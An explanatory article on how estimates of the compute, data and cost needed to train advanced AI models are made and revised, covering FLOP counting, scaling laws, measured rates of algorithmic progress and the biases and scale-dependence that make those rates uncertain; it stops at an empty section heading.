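# How resource estimates for building advanced AI systems change as understanding improves

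## What a resource estimate is and why it changes

A resource estimate is a figure for the computation, data or money needed to build an AI system with a stated ability. Companies use these figures to plan data centres, forecasters use them to guess when a given kind of AI will arrive, and the European Union's AI Act ties some legal duties to the amount of computation used to train a model. The figures change a great deal. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), reported training a model with a higher test score for about $73. Other estimates have risen, some tenfold or more.

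### Training runs and how to count them

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The biggest version of GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion. Developers feed the model text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how far off those probabilities were by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.28, for example, means that the right token typically got a probability of about 1 in 27. After each batch of text, the training program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run repeats this process over billions or trillions of tokens.

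Loss is easy to measure, but a user can learn little from it about what a model can do. So developers also report results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The score in Karpathy's comparison combines results from 22 benchmarks.

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these in a run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave an approximation that is now standard:

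C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, splits that pass into two operations per parameter for carrying the error signal back through the layers and two for finding the change to the parameter itself.

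The rule leaves out the compute used for attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, attention typically accounts for less than 10% of the total. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), also from DeepMind, gives 5.76 × 10^23.

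What to count is partly a matter of convention, so two careful people can report different totals for the same model. In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger "teacher" model. The teacher has to process text too, so *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* (2026) adds two operations per teacher parameter per token. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act (2025) accept the factor-of-six rule for some large models and allow a 30% margin of error. For the most heavily regulated models, the guidelines count the compute that generates private synthetic training data but not the compute that trained a distillation teacher.

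### A requirement depends on ability and knowledge

The compute needed to reach a given ability depends on the methods available, so a requirement is only defined for a particular date or body of knowledge. The function R(A, K) gives the least compute, data or money needed to reach ability A with the methods in a body of knowledge K.

If K stays fixed, R rises steeply with A. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula for the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss with early-2020 methods. In their fit, loss falls only as the 0.05 power of compute, which implies that lowering the loss from 2.5 to 2.0 takes about 87 times the compute, from roughly 3 × 10^20 to 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

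If the target ability stays fixed while knowledge grows, the resources needed to reach it can only fall or stay the same, because a builder who learns a new method can still use the old one. This assumes that nobody loses access to data or chips. The cost of matching GPT-2's ability, which is a fixed target, has fallen by a factor of nearly 600 in seven years.

However, cost and compute requirements do not fall at the same rate. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach breaks down an earlier part of the same decline, from roughly $50,000 in 2019 to $672 for a replication by Karpathy in 2024. By Gundlach's estimate, cheaper hardware accounted for about a factor of ten of this 74-fold fall in cost, better use of the chips for a little over two, and a lower compute requirement (fewer operations) for only about three. Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be off by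 a factor of four.

### Requirement, estimate, spending and the cost of a first success

Discussions of what an AI system "costs" often slide between four different quantities.

One is the true requirement, R(A, K), which nobody observes directly. A successful run only sets an upper limit on it. Karpathy's run proves that $73 was enough in January 2026, but someone with the same knowledge and more patience might have done it for $50.

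An estimate of the requirement is a person's best guess and has its own error. Even the compute used in a finished training run is often uncertain, though it should be far easier to establish. *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, gives a range of a factor of 3 either way for entries marked "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". GPT-4 is marked "speculative" because Epoch had to work from second-hand reports.

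Developers decide how much to spend, and their spending can move in the opposite direction from the resources required. The compute used in AI training runs has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, mostly because developers spent more. The compute needed for any fixed level of performance fell over the same period, so the growth doesn't show that AI was getting harder to build. Developers also deliberately use more training compute than they need to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many train a small model on far more text than would be optimal for training alone, because a small model takes less compute to run afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists the finding that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training, the later stages of training, with a smaller model.

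The first developer to succeed also pays for everything it tried along the way. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A later developer who already knows what works can skip some of this. The European Commission's count also leaves out exploratory research, so the official compute figure for a model can be far below the compute its developer used to create it.

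### Three reasons a published estimate changes

The clearest evidence of improving methods comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 successive records between May 2024 and March 2026, over which the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a time of 81.2 seconds. The chips and the target stayed the same, so the gain came from better knowledge of how to train the model. Gundlach estimates that almost all of it came from using fewer operations. Researchers express such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to increase for the older method to match the newer one. METR cautions that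 a model this small may be a poor guide to the largest ones.

An estimate can also change because it was wrong. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, or about 3.2 times each. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large the parameter adjustments are over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for runs of every length, which distorted the results for runs on less data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their finding by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks.

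That correction raised the estimate of how much data a model of a given size needs. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter and Gopher on about one. At Chinchilla's ratio, a model as large as Gopher would need 5.6 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion, nearly 19 times as many. The same finding was also an improved method that lowered the compute needed to reach a given loss, since developers who knew the better split between model size and data could get more out of the same compute budget.

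The cost of running a model provides a simpler example of an upward correction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o3, at its high-compute setting, cost between $1,900 and $4,560 per task on a set of reasoning puzzles. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reported that the foundation behind the test later revised its figure from around $3,000 to closer to $30,000. The test was already over, so a change of method could not explain the increase. The same reasoning applies to training. R(A, K) cannot rise as knowledge grows, so if an estimate rises while the target stays the same, the earlier estimate was too low.

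Finally, an estimate can also change because the target changed, which is easy to miss when the name stays the same. In January 2026, "training GPT-2" took Karpathy 3.04 hours on eight H100 chips. Two months later, the speedrun record, which people also describe as training GPT-2, was 1.43 minutes, also on eight H100s. That is about 128 times faster, almost entirely because the targets differed. Karpathy was matching the benchmark score of the full-sized GPT-2, while the speedrun contestants were aiming for a loss that suits the smallest version.

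### When a falling requirement meets a rising budget

Forecasts of when a system becomes affordable combine two moving quantities. Take an invented case in which some ability requires 10^28 FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year, while the largest available budget is 10^26 FLOP and grows fourfold a year. After t years the requirement is 10^28 / 3^t and the budget is 10^26 × 4^t. The two are equal when

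12^t = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln 12 ≈ 1.85 years.

At that point, the budget has grown 13-fold and the requirement has shrunk nearly eightfold, to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP each, so nobody ever uses the 10^28 FLOP in the original estimate.

Now let the requirement fall only 1.5-fold a year. The condition becomes 6^t = 100, and the crossing comes after 2.57 years, at about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The slower fall costs less than nine months of delay, because the growing budget closes most of the gap. How much the rate of fall matters depends heavily on that growth:

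| Yearly fall in the requirement | Years to crossing, budget growing 4-fold a year | Budget growing 2.5-fold a year | Budget fixed at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 5.0 | never |
| 1.5-fold | 2.6 | 3.5 | 11.4 |
| 3-fold | 1.9 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

With a fixed budget, a threefold yearly fall brings the crossing more than seven years sooner than a 1.5-fold fall. The invented numbers are close to real ones. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, and fourfold yearly growth is a little below the trend since 2010. Fourfold growth may be hard to sustain, because Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. How fast the requirement falls is much less certain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses around tenfold a year, with an 80%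 interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If the budget grows fourfold a year, the crossing is between about ten months and 2.2 years away across that interval.

Errors in the starting figures also change the crossing date. Each factor of ten added to the initial gap delays the crossing by about eleven months in the threefold case and about fifteen in the 1.5-fold case. A forecaster can be off by a factor of ten just by assuming that a company could spend its whole research budget on one final run. The 10^28 figure could be off by much more if no one has yet built a system with the ability in question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that nobody can usefully estimate such a number before knowing how the system would be built.

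## Measuring how fast compute requirements fall

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Part of the fall usually comes from better training data, so some researchers prefer the term software progress. Published estimates of its speed differ widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and some estimates are below 3-fold.

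### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Suppose an older method needs C_old FLOP to reach some level of performance and a newer method needs C_new. The compute-equivalent gain of the newer method is

G = C_old / C_new

A method that halves the compute needed to reach a given ability has a gain of 2. The gain from changes in the whole body of knowledge between two dates is R(A, K_old) / R(A, K_new), with the same ability A in both terms.

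Effective compute expresses a training run in terms of the older method. If the run uses C physical FLOP, then

C_eff = G × C

Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer would need to get the same result with the methods of a base year. A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP with methods five times as efficient as those of 2020 has an effective compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, measured against 2020. The growth rate of effective compute is therefore the growth in physical compute multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4-fold a year and, after accounting for better algorithms, gives a deliberately cautious estimate of 10-fold a year for effective compute.

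Some researchers report a halving time of h months and others a yearly factor f. The conversion is

f = 2^(12/h)

If compute requirements halve every 16 months, they fall about 1.7-fold a year. Halving every 8 months is a fall of about 2.8-fold a year, and halving every 3.6 months is a tenfold fall. Over five years, these rates compound to reductions of about 14-fold, 180-fold and 100,000-fold.

### Image classifiers and older algorithms

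Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much the compute needed for image recognition had fallen. They started from AlexNet, the 2012 system that set off modern interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their version of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images (its "top-5 accuracy"). They retrained a series of later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to match that accuracy.

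The best of them, EfficientNet-b0 from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It took 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass used half as much compute. The compute required therefore halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the trend of transistor counts on a chip doubling every two years, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

The 44-fold gain is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the calculated gain would have been 30-fold. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the learning-rate schedule of the later models, the measured gain often rose two- to fourfold. A more demanding accuracy target, however, gave nearly the same halving time, 17 months. Compute requirements fell much faster in machine translation, where a 2017 system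 matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute, a halving time of six months.

Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 25-fold efficiency gain they had measured up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in the compute used for the largest training runs, and estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They thought this was probably too low, because their method only covers gains made after someone has first reached the target, which leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible. They guessed that the arrival of a new capability might represent a hundredfold gain or more.

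Mixed-integer programming, an older area of computing, provides a comparison. It means finding the best value of some quantity, such as the cost of a schedule, when the solution must obey constraints and some variables must be whole numbers. On a benchmark of 1,892 such problems, commercial software running on the same hardware became twice as fast every 13 months for 21 years. However, Hernandez and Brown point out that the benchmark's designer ran a company that sold one of the programs.

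*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews several later studies with more mixed results. Koch and colleagues compared solvers from around 2001 and 2020 and found a 50-fold speedup for mixed-integer problems and a 9-fold speedup for linear programming, the simpler case in which no variable has to be a whole number. These speedups amount to only about 23% and 12% a year, though the newer solvers could also handle many problems that the older ones could not. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider studied SAT solvers, which decide whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. They ran 2019 solvers on 1999 hardware and early-2000s solvers on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so algorithms and hardware had contributed about equally to progress over those twenty years.

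Some areas improve more slowly. Sherry and Thompson studied over 100 families of algorithms and found that 30 to 43% of them had improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size, while many had stagnated. Katja Grace compared several fields in 2013 and advised treating the measured rates as optimistic, partly because people tend to notice and measure problems where progress is fast.

### A formula fitted to 231 language models

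The result of a comparison like the AlexNet one depends on the chosen target. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, from Epoch AI, reports that estimates can differ by about a factor of ten between an easy target and a hard one, because an early model might need almost unlimited compute to match a recent one. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu avoided choosing a target by fitting one formula to many image classifiers at once, and found a halving time of 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Anson Ho's *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that this in effect averages over targets. The method needs a lot of data, however, and assumes a particular scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data.

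Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They collected results for over 400 models on three standard sets of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. For 231 of the models they had the four things they needed: the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. They began with the scaling law from the Chinchilla paper,

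L = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

where L is the loss and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the extra loss due to a finite model and finite data.

They then replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow with the calendar year Y:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

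Here Y₀ is a reference year. A positive g_D means that a later developer gets the same benefit from fewer tokens. Since training compute is about 6ND, the growth rate of effective compute is g_N + g_D. For example, if effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data doubled every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each one's predictions on models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) quotes "2-6x per year" from a 2024 study, which matches this range.

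The true uncertainty is larger. When the researchers pooled their ten best versions of the formula, the median hardly changed, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, equivalent to between 1.6-fold and 256-fold a year. Anson Ho reports for Epoch AI that a later calculation with updated data gives an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

In the same fit, the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, had a compute-equivalent gain of about 7.2 over competing designs, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The estimate of 7.2 equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

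The estimated rate implies a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period from 2014 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues caution that their data contain no direct example of a gain even half that size. Nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute to provide one.

The formula also does not measure algorithms directly. It attributes any improvement that N and D cannot explain to the passing of time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth not explained by increases in labour and capital, which economists usually attribute to productivity. The formula's residual includes the effects of better training text as well as better algorithms, and would also include any drift towards more favourable ways of running the test.

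### Lines on a graph

Anson Ho calls the other common approach "lines on a graph". A researcher chooses a level of capability and looks for models that reached it with less compute than any model before them. The researcher then plots the logarithm of those models' compute against their release dates and fits a line, whose slope gives the rate of progress.

To measure how fast compute requirements fall, researchers need a measure of capability that stays useful for years, but most benchmarks become too easy long before that. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty value, which they estimated from 1,324 scores. They assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's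 difficulty, reaching 50% when the two are equal. On this scale, the original GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 from August 2025 has 2.65.

They then drew lines for ten narrow bands of capability. The median yearly fall in compute was about 10-fold, but the range was from 2-fold to 400-fold. The band from 0.9 to 1.2 gave 3-fold and the next, from 1.2 to 1.5, gave 400-fold. Each band contains so few models that a single pair can produce an absurd slope. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a fall of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

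For their main estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues used a formula instead:

capability = k × ln(C) + s

The slope k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and s is the quality of the software. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three Meta families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1) gave an average k of 0.168. The algorithms and data stay the same within a family, so differences in capability should come from compute. Among the most capable models, s rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold.

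The estimated rate depends almost entirely on k, and each model family used to estimate k contained only four models. If more compute adds little capability, better software must account for more of the observed improvement. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a rate of 4-fold a year, and the LLaMA 3.1 family gives 20-fold. Including the statistical uncertainty for each family widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold.

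Other analyses of the same data are no more consistent. Estimating k from all the models together gives 2.7-fold a year. The researchers expect that figure to be too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, and the slope for compute includes the effects of both. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gives 20-fold.

### The estimates side by side

Several researchers have since each combined the evidence into a single estimate. In February 2026, Anson Ho guessed that compute requirements fall about 10-fold a year. This guess covers all training, including post-training, which most of the earlier estimates capture poorly. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated about 6.3-fold a year in a LessWrong post on rates of software and hardware progress.

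The newest estimate, published in October 2026, is a fall of about 2.5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reached it by pooling four earlier estimates. Half the weight went to the fall in compute needed to run a model at a fixed benchmark score, which *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) put at about 3-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half went to the 8.4-month and 9-month halving times above and to a much lower figure that counts only gains that are the same at every scale of training. Without that last figure, the pooled rate would be about 3-fold a year.

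| Estimate | What it measures | Central yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute, image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute, image classifiers | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (1.5–64 with updated data) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Training compute for a fixed capability score | 6 | 1–50 |
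| Same data, lines on a graph | As above | 10 | 2–400 (range across bands) |
| Same data, ordinary regression | As above | 20 | 7–40 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Compute to run a model at a fixed benchmark score | 3 | 1.5–6.8 (90%, for one science benchmark) |
| Anson Ho, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Tadepalli, pooled | Mixture of training and running compute | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

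The table omits the estimate of roughly 60-fold a year from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That estimate is for how quickly later developers match a capability someone else has already reached.

These differences affect predictions of whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up their own progress on a fixed stock of chips. In Tadepalli's model of this question, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than all the other inputs combined.

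### Undisclosed compute and familiar tests

Each model in these datasets needs a release date, a measure of its capability and an estimate of its training compute. Companies seldom publish training compute, so the estimate is often missing or rough. Random errors in it only add noise to the measured rate at which compute requirements fall. It is a worse problem if the uncounted share of compute grows over time. Developers have recently used larger models to write training text for smaller ones, and the usual count leaves out the larger model's compute. Anson Ho notes that this makes the smaller model look more efficient than it was.

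Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to limit this error by excluding models they knew were distilled. Putting those models back changed the estimate only slightly, from about 6-fold to about 5-fold. However, companies don't always say which models they distilled, so some distilled models may have been in the data both times.

Companies could measure the fall in compute requirements much better using their own records. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that they measure their algorithmic progress every few months and asks them to publish the data.

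Developers can also train specifically for well-known benchmarks, which would make software look better than it is for other uses. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by splitting recent benchmarks into those with a result reported by a major AI company and those without. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks, a little over a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test is fairly weak, with only 19 benchmarks, and it would miss any training that raised scores on both groups without helping in real work. Anson Ho thinks this problem should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress.

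### When better laboratories choose different amounts of compute

The formula that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted assumes that software quality depends only on the date, so that all laboratories have equally good software in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this assumption can distort the result.

Suppose the laboratories with the best algorithms feel less need for huge datasets, since they can already beat their rivals without them. Then models trained on little data will do surprisingly well, for reasons the formula doesn't include. The fit concludes that data matter less than they really do, which makes the exponent β too small. The rate of progress in data efficiency is

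g_D = (yearly improvement in the fit) / β

so a β that is too small makes progress look too fast. The bias can also run the other way. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, the fit gives data credit for the algorithms, and progress looks too slow.

Whitfill is unsure which is more common, but some evidence points to an overestimate. In experiments where researchers varied the amount of data and kept the algorithm the same, β was about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the fit to published models. Taken at face value, the difference means the fit overstates the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

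Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates. With a true rate of 45% a year, the method gave 93% when better laboratories tended to use less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they tended to use more (a correlation of +0.5). The exact numbers depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ in quality.

If the full factor of nine applied to model size as well as data, the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 12% a year. That seems too slow, since the NanoGPT speedrun alone brought a 31-fold gain in under two years, though on a very small model. Anson Ho calls Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, because different methods and individual comparisons of old and new models all suggest similar rates. One such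 comparison, between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used the same amount of training compute, suggests a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

Whitfill says the same problem affects almost every estimate based on published models, so agreement between methods is weaker support than it looks. The LLaMA comparison avoids part of the problem by measuring the value of compute within one model family, but it relies on a dozen models from one company. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers set the compute and the algorithm themselves. Later in 2025, Whitfill still used observational data, estimating with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker that progress was about 3-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2-fold to 40-fold.

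### Similar numbers for different quantities

Three often-quoted figures are similar when expressed as halving times. The first is the 8-month halving time for language models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold a year, or 6 months, and *The Price of Progress* gives 3-fold a year, or about 7.5 months. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, that the agreement is a coincidence because the figures describe different things.

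The 8-month figure refers to the compute needed to train a model to a given loss. Byrnes thinks most of the measured efficiency gains come from a couple of old improvements that became more valuable as training runs grew, so these gains can increase without any new inventions.

Amodei was describing the many improvements a company finds in its own work, including ways to use its hardware better. Byrnes suspects that this involves some double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. It buys more chips, which makes them harder to coordinate, and the share drops to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But anyone who also counts the extra chips at the usual 60% has included the same improvement twice.

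Byrnes accepts the figure from *The Price of Progress*, which is about running a model, and attributes the fall mainly to companies distilling ever-better large models into small ones. A small model this year can match a larger one from last year partly because somebody spent more on training the large model it was distilled from. The cost of running a model at a given level can therefore fall quickly even if the compute needed to first reach that level doesn't fall as much.

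Byrnes sorts progress in language models into five kinds:

- improvements to the core learning algorithm
- methods that let a model handle much longer texts
- tuning for particular hardware
- better data, including distillation
- changes that efficiency doesn't capture well, such as training models to reason at length before they answer

Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, have probably totaled less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. Hardware tuning can give large gains, but only until a chip is fully used.

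As a check, Byrnes splits the roughly 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026 into plausible factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. That is the same as the AlexNet rate and far below Anson Ho's 10-fold. The comparison covers one small model on one set of benchmarks, and Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, offers the breakdown only as one that would fit the total.

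## Why the measured gain depends on scale and baseline

Most of the estimates above express progress as a single yearly factor, as if a better method saved the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a very large one. That is roughly true of some methods, but others are scale-dependent innovations, whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute used. Two of these may account for most of the progress that researchers have measured in language models.

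### A gain that grows with compute

The reducible loss is the part of a model's loss above the floor E. Suppose it falls as a × C^(−α) with an older method and as a′ × C^(−α′) with a newer one. A developer who spends C FLOP on the older method could reach the same loss with some other amount, C_new, on the newer method. The two losses are equal when

a × C^(−α) = a′ × C_new^(−α′)

Solving for C_new gives (a′/a)^(1/α′) × C^(α/α′), so the gain is

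G = C / C_new = (a/a′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

If the two exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the two methods then appear as parallel lines. If α′ is larger than α, the lines spread apart as compute grows.

If α = 0.08 and α′ = 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.2, or by a factor of about 1.6 for each tenfold rise in C. A method with a gain of 2 at 10^18 FLOP would have a gain of 20 at 10^23 FLOP, even if nobody improved it. At 10^16 FLOP its gain would be only 0.8, so it would be worse than the method it replaces.

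The main estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues, about 6-fold a year, assumes parallel lines, because in their formula better software raises s but does not change the slope k. They acknowledge that progress might raise k instead, but had too few frontier models at very different scales to check.

### Taking a modern Transformer apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions produced the measured gains. The results below are from the latest revision unless stated otherwise.

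Researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They took a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped in older components, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the inputs of each layer instead of its outputs | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain stochastic gradient descent as the rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |
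| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the non-linear function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of the older layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues found that the combined effect of several improvements was much smaller than the product of their separate gains, which researchers often use as an estimate. They built a "Retro" Transformer by returning four components to roughly their 2017 state. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but they measured 1.33 times. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an earlier design that processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, and they measured a 7.9-fold gain.

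Their explanation is that the parts of a modern model are suited to one another, so putting an old part into a new model can do more damage than the same part did in the old model, much as a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Multiplying published improvements together will therefore probably overstate the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers proposing a method usually reported larger gains for it than later comparisons did, so the published figures tend to be high even before they are multiplied.

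The innovations tested in the small experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from the literature that other innovations added less than another tenfold. The combined gain is under 100-fold, while the formula that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to published models implies a 22,000-fold gain.

### From small runs to a 3,360-fold gain

To see whether scale could explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text. The LSTMs had up to about 20 million parameters and the Transformers up to 29 million, and every run used less than 10^18 FLOP. They subtracted an assumed minimum loss of 1.9 from the measured losses and fitted a line to the best results at each level of compute.

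The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. With these values, the formula above makes the gain grow by a factor of about 1.9 for each tenfold rise in the LSTM's compute. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, so the later components hardly changed it. The difference between LSTMs and Transformers was already visible in the small runs. In the first version of the paper, the gain rose from about 6 at a loss of 5.3 to 26 at a loss of 4.4.

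They found one other strongly scale-dependent change, the switch from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. They calculated this gain algebraically instead of running experiments, assuming the Chinchilla scaling law is correct and working out how much compute a developer would waste by following the older rule. Their formula gives a gain of about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, almost exactly 1 at 10^19, 3.4 at 10^22 and 7.3 at 10^23. The two rules recommend nearly the same split around 10^19 FLOP, so following the older rule wasted little compute until training runs became much larger.

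Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to the compute that notable models used in 2023, on the trend line from Epoch AI's database. The total gain over LSTMs came to 3,360-fold, the product of three rounded factors:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with Transformers scaled by the Kaplan rule
- 3.7 from switching to the Chinchilla rule
- 2.6 from everything else, including a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks

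On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up about 88% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues reported a 6,930-fold gain in both the first version of the paper and their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference.

A 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 averages about 2.1-fold a year. It is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain the paper set out to explain. The paper's first version left a gap about half that size and suggested that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens or many small innovations might fill it.

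### Two rates of progress for the same models

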